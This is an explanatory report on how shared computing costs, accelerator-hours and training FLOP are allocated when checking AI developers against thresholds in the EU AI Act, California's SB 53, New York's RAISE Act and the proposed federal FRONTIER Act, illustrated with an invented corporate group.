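# Allocating Shared Compute Costs to AI Training and Inference for Legal and Safety Thresholds

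## Why shared computing complicates a threshold

Some laws and company policies on AI safety apply only to models or developers above a certain size, measured by training compute, development spending or revenue. These figures are easy to establish for a company that trains one model on dedicated machines, but few large developers work that way. Google and Meta run their AI laboratories on chips that are also used to recommend posts and choose advertisements, and other developers rent chips from firms that build AI models themselves. Checking whether such a developer exceeds a threshold requires deciding how much of the shared computing to count as AI development. This decision is called an allocation, and people can reach different allocations from the same records.

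Outside estimates of a laboratory's computing can vary widely when it is unclear how its parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, used the equivalent of about 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Its estimate for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is 551,000 to 700,000. The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom for DeepMind and about 1.3 times for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI attributes the wide ranges for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory to uncertainty over how the parent companies divide their chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other AI applications. Google presumably knows its own split far better, but a regulator with only public documents would start with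 roughly the same uncertainty as Epoch AI.

### Operations, hours and utilisation

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers of large language models usually pretrain a model on large, varied data, then fine-tune it on narrower data. They often then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training program adjusts the weights according to how well those answers score.

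Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, for customers or for the firm's own staff. A single answer takes far less computing than a training run, but total inference for hundreds of millions of users can exceed training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. Training and inference also overlap. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers, so a good part of that training is inference.

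The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends using "FLOP" only for the number of operations, because readers easily confuse it with the speed.

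The people who run a cluster usually log something else, the accelerator-hour. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and an accelerator-hour is one such chip reserved for one hour. A reserved chip does not work at full speed for the whole hour. It waits for data and for other chips, and it stands still while engineers restart a failed job. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The conversion from hours to operations is then:

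FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation in the other direction, converting estimates of FLOP into hours and then, with an hourly rental price, into dollars. Their assumptions show how loosely hours and operations are linked. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining, so one accelerator-hour yields between about 5 × 10^17 and 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, they assume a lower utilisation, but the range is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The discrepancy suggests that nobody outside the companies knows the figure well. The peak also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. For a model trained with shorter, eight-bit numbers, they use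 a peak about 1.5 times as high.

Denain and Wu also point out that research experiments tend to reach lower utilisation than final training runs, because researchers spend more of the reserved time waiting, debugging and recovering from failures. An experiment can therefore take as many hours and cost as much as a final training run while performing far fewer operations. A firm that divides its total operations in proportion to hours or dollars will overstate the FLOP used by experiments.

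### Costs that several uses share

Accountants distinguish direct costs from shared costs. A direct cost is one that a firm can trace to a single use, such as the rent on a cluster hired for one training run. A shared cost covers something with several uses. The chips in a general-purpose cluster are a shared cost if they train a language model one day and rank advertisements the next, and so are the building, power supply and maintenance staff that support them.

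Whether a cost is direct depends on what one is costing. A cluster that only the AI laboratory uses is a direct cost of the laboratory but a shared cost of the five models trained on it.

Accountants group shared costs, such as everything a cluster costs in a year, into a cost pool. They then divide the pool in proportion to an allocation key, which is a measure such as accelerator-hours, headcount or revenue. Suppose a team uses 60% of a cluster's accelerator-hours and employs 20% of the staff. The team bears $60m of a $100m pool if the key is accelerator-hours and $20m if it is headcount, even though the cluster ran the same jobs. Idle capacity, meaning chips that the firm pays for but that run no jobs, needs a further rule because the idle hours are not logged to any team.

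A company can have this problem even without a parent or sister business. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does little besides AI, so few would dispute that its computing is AI computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic describes compute in the registration statement for its planned share sale as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". That compute cost $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, of which Anthropic attributes $2.38bn to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93bn of the rest went to training, research and internal use, and at most $640m to free access. Anthropic does not disclose how it splits the cost, so readers of the filing cannot check the allocation.

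### Which company, which activity, which model

Larger groups share computing in several ways. A laboratory can be part of a large company and use that company's fleet, as Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs do. A subsidiary can train on a cluster that its parent owns. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and uses the Colossus data centres in Memphis, is close to this arrangement. A developer can also rent capacity to others, as SpaceX does on a large scale. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue from tenants such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI rather than from its own models.

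In all of these arrangements "allocation" can refer to three separate questions:

- Which legal entity bears the computing?
- Which activity used it?
- Which model did it produce?

A limit on training operations applies to a model, while a limit on spending or revenue applies to a company, sometimes together with other companies under the same control.

It can be hard to decide which company computing should be attributed to, because different companies may own the chips, pay for them and control what they do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) discusses the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Counting them as OpenAI's would raise its total compute by around 25%, with an upper bound of 50%. Epoch AI calls the choice debatable, and more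 information about the hardware would not settle it.

A company's divisions do not always correspond to separate uses of compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. That half cannot all be set aside as computing for outside customers, because the division also runs Gemini, DeepMind's own model, for business users. Gemini's inference is therefore split between the cloud division and the rest of the company. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 put the split between frontier AI and recommender systems at roughly half and half. The recommender systems are themselves large transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Epoch AI warns that work on frontier AI may carry over into them. Improving a training method used for both, for example, does not fit entirely into either category.

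Even a perfect record of what computing was used for would not settle which model it should count towards. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of models that it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, among other things. One experiment may inform several later models or none. How this spending is allocated can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final run in its title, but adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. It infers this from OpenAI's rising research budget, which was not itemised by model, so the reversal is plausible but unconfirmed.

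In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reports that Anthropic gets the site's full computing power, more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and that SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2. The entity using the compute is about as clear here as it ever is, because SpaceX supplies the chips and Anthropic pays for them and can use all of them.

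Those terms alone don't show whether the chips are training anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic said it planned to use the capacity primarily to relieve bottlenecks for its paying users, which suggests inference. But "primarily" leaves room for other uses, and Anthropic could move other work to the site without changing the lease. Even if every chip served customers, an observer would still not know which Claude models they were running.

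SpaceX states in its registration statement that it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to the same passage, Anthropic is renting capacity across both sites, for $1.25bn a month through May 2029 once the capacity is fully available. The passage doesn't give enough information to work out what share of Colossus 2 went to Grok 5, or which company inside the SpaceX group bears the cost of that share.

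### An invented group

Real companies disclose too little for anyone to trace how computing is divided, from the cluster log to the final figure, so this example uses an invented group. Its numbers are not based on any company's accounts and are round to make the arithmetic easy to check.

The group consists of a parent with a large advertising business and an AI unit that earns 5% of group revenue. At the start of a three-year period, the parent pays $3.0bn for 50,000 accelerators. It spreads the purchase price evenly over five years in its accounts, so two years of write-offs remain when the three-year period ends. Power, upkeep and staff for the cluster cost another $150m a year.

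A year has 8,760 hours, so 50,000 accelerators provide 438 million accelerator-hours. The group uses them as follows.

| Use of the cluster | Accelerator-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Training advertising-ranking models | 60m |
| Running advertising-ranking models | 120m |
| Pretraining one general model | 65m |
| Reinforcement learning for that general model | 25m |
| Research experiments | 45m |
| Inference with general models | 75m |
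| Idle | 48m |
| Total | 438m |

The pattern repeats in each of the three years, with a new general model every year.

The invented group has a better log than most outsiders will ever see, but allocating its compute still requires choices. The parent paid for everything, so the AI unit bears a cost only if the parent assigns one to it. "Training" covers 90m hours if it means only the general model, and 150m if it also includes the models that rank advertisements. The log doesn't attribute the 45m hours of experiments to any model. It also counts reserved hours, so converting them to FLOP would require the chips' peak speed and each job's utilisation.

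## What laws and company safety frameworks measure

How much these choices matter depends on the rule a developer has to check. Many rules combine a figure for the model with one for the company, so a small firm with a very large model has fewer duties than a large firm with the same model.

### Training operations

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its provider must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

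Because the threshold creates only a presumption, a provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding it, and the European Commission can put a model below it into the category. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It therefore has to estimate a training run's total compute before the run ends.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a threshold ten times higher. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because both types count, a developer can't lower its total by switching from one to the other. The total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so a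 firm that applies more reinforcement learning to an older model adds to that model's existing total. A person who has begun training already counts as a frontier developer if they intend to use that much computing.

Neither threshold depends on who owns the chips or what they cost. A group with a shared cluster has to separate the operations that went into one model from everything else, but it doesn't have to put a price on them. In the invented group, the 180m hours a year spent on advertising-ranking models can be excluded, because SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only ranks advertisements meets none of these conditions, however large it is. It is harder to say whether any of the 45m hours of experiments belong in the general model's total.

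### Compute at market prices

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to value that computing at the average market price of cloud compute when training began, regardless of what they actually paid.

This method removes most of the cost accounting. A laboratory that gets its chips free from a parent company arrives at the same figure as one that rents them, and neither has to decide how fast the chips lose value or who pays for idle ones. The laboratory still needs to know how many hours went into the model and what price to apply. The invented group uses 90m accelerator-hours a year for pretraining and reinforcement learning on its general model. That computing is worth $180m at $2 an hour, which passes the test,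 but $90m at $1 an hour, which does not. SB 1047 left the estimate to the developer as long as it was reasonable, and cloud prices vary by chip and contract length.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also used compute cost. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5m and had spent more than $100m in total on compute for training frontier models.

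The $5m figure mattered mainly for distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a larger model. An ordinary frontier model already had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100m in compute cost, so one such model was enough to meet both parts of the company test. The aggregate made more difference to a developer with several cheaper distilled models. That developer would have had to add up the models' costs, but would not have had to assign each hour of shared work to a particular model, as long as the hour went to training one of them.

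The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, again uses compute cost as a threshold. It would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems whose training used more than $100m of computing at US cloud prices, but it covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator also earned at least $500m from it in the previous year.

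Under that second test, a company may also have to allocate revenue. A company that sells subscriptions to one chatbot can probably say what the chatbot earned. A model's earnings are much less clear when a company builds it into a search engine funded by advertisers, or into an office suite that customers already paid for. The company would have to decide how much of the product's revenue came from the model, and it could do that in many ways.

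### Revenue of the whole group

SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, so applying its revenue test doesn't require the cluster log. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, together had annual gross revenues above $500m in the preceding calendar year. Suppose the invented group takes in $8bn a year and its AI unit brings in 5% of that. The unit's $400m would fall below the limit on its own, but the group's revenue is sixteen times the limit.

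New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which enacted them in 2026. The amended Act drops the compute-cost tests but keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. Like California's law, it defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500m, including affiliates' revenue.

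The change brings some developers under the Act and removes others. A laboratory that has spent $400m on training frontier models and sells nothing was a large developer under the original text but isn't one now. A rich group that trains a 10^26 model for $60m was outside the original Act and is now covered. The second case may become more common as computing gets cheaper.

According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois's, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes. That doesn't establish that Illinois uses the same revenue figure, so a developer would need to check the Illinois text for its size test.

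Utah came close to adopting California's pair of thresholds. Its HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500m a year. The bill failed in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

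The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the federal bill that Trahan's office summarises, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The allocation of shared costs matters most for this bill, because its upper tiers depend on what a company spends on developing AI.

An earlier draft by the same two members defined large developers as those with gross revenue above $500m in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that test, a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised this as the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

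The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers in its July 2026 text. The lowest covers any "frontier developer", an entity that has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The upper two add tests of revenue and spending.

| Tier | Gross revenues over 36 months | AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Main duties added |
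|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50m | At least $1bn | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5bn | At least $10bn | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company must pass both tests to enter a tier. The bill therefore closes the loophole only in the lowest tier. A laboratory that spends $5bn and earns nothing would have to report on its models and their incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit, because it would fail the $50m revenue test. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier.

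Both figures are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, and the company must recalculate them on the first day of each month. The lower spending threshold averages about $28m a month and the higher one about $278m. Once the law's initial grace periods have passed, a company generally has 90 days to comply after first crossing a threshold. Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1m a day.

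The expenditures are amounts "paid or incurred" that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". Development costs include researchers' salaries and training data as well as computing, so a company can reach $1bn while spending less than that on computing.

The list omits ordinary inference, although it may be the cluster's largest cost. Inference during reinforcement learning presumably counts, since it is a cost of training. A company must therefore divide a cluster's costs by activity before it can apply the test. The bill gives no formula for this division, only the word "attributable".

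### Chips that a company buys outright

The definition applies whether the company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises the amounts. A company expenses a cost by charging it all against profit immediately, and capitalises it by recording an asset, such as a chip, and charging the cost over several years. Developers capitalise most of the chips they own, so without this clause a company could have argued that buying a cluster was an investment, not an expenditure.

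If the clause makes accounting treatment irrelevant, the whole purchase price presumably counts when the company pays it or becomes liable for it. But the company can't know then what share of the chips' future hours will go to training. It would have to forecast the share or correct the figure later, and the bill provides for neither.

The invented group's $3.0bn purchase falls within the first 36 months and makes up most of the rolling total. Soon afterwards the purchase drops out of the window, leaving only $150m a year for power, upkeep and staff. Unless the group has bought more chips or spends heavily on other development, it leaves the large tier, even though the same cluster is still training a new general model every year. Most real developers buy chips continually, which smooths the total, but a smaller developer that builds a single large cluster would not get this smoothing.

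The definition also doesn't make clear whose development counts. If Anthropic trains models at Colossus 1, the data centre it leases from SpaceX, its rent is plainly a development expenditure. But what SpaceX paid for the chips is arguably "attributable" to AI training too, because the definition isn't limited to the payer's own models. The same chips would then count towards both companies' totals, and cloud providers that also train frontier models could reach the top tier partly through their customers' work. An agency or court would probably avoid this result by reading the definition as covering only a developer's own work, although the text doesn't include that limit.

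### Does the spending test reach advertising models?

The bill doesn't cover a company that only builds models for ranking advertisements. Such models aren't foundation models, so the company isn't a frontier developer and the spending test doesn't apply to it.

If the company, or a group like the invented one, also trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer. Its tier then depends on spending attributable to "artificial intelligence", a term the bill doesn't qualify with "frontier" or "foundation". The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A model that predicts which advertisement a user will click easily fits this definition. On the plain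 words, the spending that counts includes the cost of training that model but not the cost of running it.

The rest of the bill supports the literal reading. It uses "frontier model" and "foundation model" in many other places, and courts usually assume that a legislature intends a difference in meaning when it uses a narrower term in one provision and a broader one in another. A company also could not easily classify the constant retraining of its ranking models on new click data as routine operation, because the definition lists training separately from development.

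A company would answer that the bill is about catastrophic risk and that ranking advertisements contributes nothing to that risk. It could point to the provision on updating the thresholds. Under that provision, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must aim to cover developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the others. This is some evidence of the bill's purpose, but the provision concerns how high the thresholds should be, not which spending counts toward the total. The Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, and raising one would exempt frontier spending along with advertising spending. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". The literal reading therefore seems better for the July text, though a one-word amendment could reverse it.

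Whether advertising models count may make little difference for the largest companies. Epoch AI's low estimate for Google DeepMind was the equivalent of 1.0 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If an hour on each chip costs only $1 and half the hours go to development, DeepMind would use about $4.4bn of development computing a year and pass $10bn in a little over two years, even without counting advertising models. The assumptions are rough, but the total leaves out salaries and all other costs.

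Including the advertising models makes more difference for a group nearer to a limit. In the invented group, all training and experiments take 195m of the 390m accelerator-hours used each year, or 135m without the advertising models. The next table applies these shares to the cluster's cost over three years, with the cost of idle chips spread over all users and the general model assumed to exceed 10^26 operations.

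| Development spending on the cluster over 36 months | Full purchase price counts | Only three years of write-offs count |
|---|---|---|
| With training of advertising models | $1.73bn | $1.13bn |
| Without it | $1.19bn | $0.78bn |

If the full purchase price counts, as the wording suggests, the group passes $1bn with or without the advertising models. If the law counted only the yearly write-offs, the group would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit only if the advertising models were included. Adding salaries would raise all four figures, perhaps enough to put them all above $1bn.

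A large developer would have to file its names, addresses, main owners and contacts with the Under Secretary, but not its spending figures, so a regulator would not see any of this arithmetic in the registration. Each company would decide for itself whether it had reached the tier, and would not file if it decided it hadn't.

### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November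 and saw a chance of a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The changes in that report include wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build their successors. Until Trahan publishes the text,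 it is unclear whether the new version keeps the spending definition.

The July text bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a federal spending test would largely have replaced the states' revenue tests. Trahan's updated version would override only weaker state laws, so a developer could face both systems. It would then need its revenue for the last calendar year for the state tests and its development spending over 36 months for the federal test.

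The $1bn and $10bn figures currently bind no one. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for frontier-safety rules in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) also expects such laws to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

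### Company safety frameworks

Developers also set their own triggers for testing in company safety frameworks. These published policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Because testing takes time, the company needs a rule for when a new model differs enough from the last one to require new tests.

Several early frameworks used multiples of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If a new method takes half the operations to reach the same performance, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute of an older model that used the same number of operations. If the developer also doubles the number of operations, the new model has four times the effective compute of the older one.

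Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months regardless of compute growth. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

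These figures come from old versions, and companies can rewrite these policies at any time. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold multiple as one of two ways to identify a notably more capable model. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its multiple with a list of situations, such as the release of a new frontier model or a significant change in how customers can use an existing one. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a multiple would first need to check that it is in the current version.

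A multiple compares the training compute of two models without using prices or revenue, so a parent company's advertising business doesn't affect it. But the company has to count compute the same way for both models. If it includes reinforcement learning for the new model but not the old one, the increase looks larger than it was.

A research experiment that finds a better training method adds nothing to the final model's own operations, but the better method raises the model's effective compute. The company therefore has to estimate how much the method improved efficiency, rather than having to divide the experiment's hours among models. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check that estimate.

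### Which allocations each trigger needs

The table below shows which of the three allocation questions apply to each trigger. Every rule requires identifying the developer, so the first column shows only whether the measured amount depends on the company. Entries for revenue tests refer to revenue because those tests don't require allocating compute.

| Trigger | Which company? | Which activity? | Which model? |
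|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act: 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): 10^26 operations and $100m at cloud prices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act: $100m of compute across frontier models | Yes | Yes | Only whether it was a frontier model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill): $100m of training compute at US cloud prices | No | Yes | Yes |
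| AI Kill Switch Act (bill): $500m earned from the system | Yes, the operator | No | Yes, revenue by system |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act: $500m annual revenue | Yes, with affiliates | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): $50m or $5bn revenue over 36 months | Yes, with affiliates | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): $1bn or $10bn development spending over 36 months | Yes, with affiliates | Yes | No |
| Early company frameworks: twofold, fourfold or sixfold effective compute | No | Yes | Yes, for both models compared |

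## Which computing counts as training

To check a model against a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, a developer has to count the operations in each job and decide which jobs to include in the model's total. Counting operations is mostly an engineering task, and the available methods give fairly similar results. There is less agreement about which jobs to include, and the disputed ones can be large.

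An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains an official method for counting training compute under the EU AI Act. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They cover only the AI Act, so a developer near the American threshold of 10^26 operations can use the method but can't assume that a California court would accept it.

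### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method is the conversion from accelerator-hours to operations, which the Commission writes as:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. If a cluster mixes several types of chip, the developer averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

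The cluster's records normally show the chips and the hours, but utilisation is harder to establish. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla put it at 20% to 60% for language-model training in a 2025 study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but giving their own views. If a developer knew everything except the utilisation, that range would leave the total uncertain by a factor of three.

The developer also needs to know which number format each job used, since a chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Measuring utilisation against one peak and then multiplying by the other makes the total wrong by a factor of about two. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024) count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, gives the reason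 that the number of operations matters most for a model's capabilities.

Developers run some operations only to save memory. During training, chips store intermediate results, called activations, for use a moment later. If memory is short, the chips can discard the activations and calculate them again, which can increase the number of operations by up to a third. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this recomputation because it doesn't make the finished model more capable. If a developer's utilisation figure includes every operation the chips performed, the developer has to subtract the recomputation.

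Heim and his co-authors prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals little about the model's design. The method works less well on shared machines. When two programs run on the same chip, current tools can't measure the utilisation of each. If one program trains with 16-bit numbers while the other serves customers with 8-bit numbers, it also isn't clear which peak applies. They recommend using the higher peak, although this makes the total too high. The method also doesn't count computing on chips that the developer doesn't control, for instance when the developer buys generated text from another laboratory's model.

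### Counting from the architecture

A developer can also ignore the chips and start from the model. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every piece of text, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training.

The factor of six comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. A finished model needs only the forward pass to answer a question, so inference takes about 2 × P operations per token.

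One of the European Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated data counts each time it is used, so another model, trained on 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, has about 10 trillion training tokens in total.

This method needs the parameter count and the number of tokens in each stage of training, and companies tend to guard these figures more closely than their chip counts. Its errors come from models that don't fit the formula:

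- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so P has to be the number of active ones. For a model with a trillion parameters of which 50 billion are active, using the full number would overstate the total twentyfold.
- If the developer freezes some parameters while training others, the frozen ones need about four operations per token, not six.
- Very long texts need extra operations, because the model relates each token to the others in the text.

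The simple formula's error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Heim and his co-authors get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

A more serious risk is that the developer leaves out a whole stage. The formula counts only the tokens that someone enters, but chips reserved for a forgotten stage still appear in the cluster's records.

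### How accurate the count has to be

Heim and his co-authors compared the two methods on 23 models for which both were possible. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For a model near 10^26, a difference of that size can put one estimate above the limit and the other below. They therefore recommend that developers report both figures and compare their geometric mean with the limit.

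The hardware and architecture estimates are not always independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation from the architecture, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, it gets the architecture estimate back. The hardware formula provides an independent check only if utilisation is measured on the chips.

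The European Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and give the total to two significant figures in any notification. Because of the 30% margin, a provider could report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the EU's limit. The guidelines contain no rule on whether to err high or low in such a case. A provider whose estimate is below the limit must keep monitoring its computing during training and after release.

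Other proposals set different tolerances. The Frontier Model Forum would allow approximations that together change total training compute by less than 5%, such as ignoring some of a network's minor calculations. Heim and his co-authors would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, because the limits are orders of magnitude apart. That much imprecision is easier to accept if regulators use a limit only to pick out models for closer examination, as Heim and Koessler recommend, than if crossing it automatically brings duties, as in California.

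### The invented group's total

Suppose the invented group's chips have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and reach 35% utilisation. Each accelerator-hour then yields 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP. The general model took 65m hours of pretraining:

65m × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Without the 25m hours of reinforcement learning, the model's training compute is below the limit of 10^26 operations. Those hours add 3.2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.13 × 10^26 and puts the model over the limit. At 30% utilisation, however, the same 90m total hours yield 9.7 × 10^25, which is under the limit. The total reaches 10^26 at a utilisation of about 31%.

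The architecture method could provide a check on the pretraining figure. If the model is dense, with 500 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would support the estimate of 35%.

Using the same utilisation for both stages is a simplification. Denain and Wu's main assumption for reinforcement learning is only 5% to 20%. If pretraining runs at 35%, reinforcement learning has to exceed about 20% for the total to reach 10^26. At 10%, the total is 9.1 × 10^25. A group with these records could not tell with confidence whether its model was over or under the American limit. The model would clearly exceed the EU's limit of 10^25, because pretraining alone would do so even at a utilisation of 5%.

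### General tests for what to include

So far the invented group has counted only pretraining and reinforcement learning. It still has to decide what to do with the 45m hours of experiments, and whether any of the 75m hours of inference helped to train the model.

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" as training, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this the rule that providers should count all computing that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, apart from exceptions it lists.

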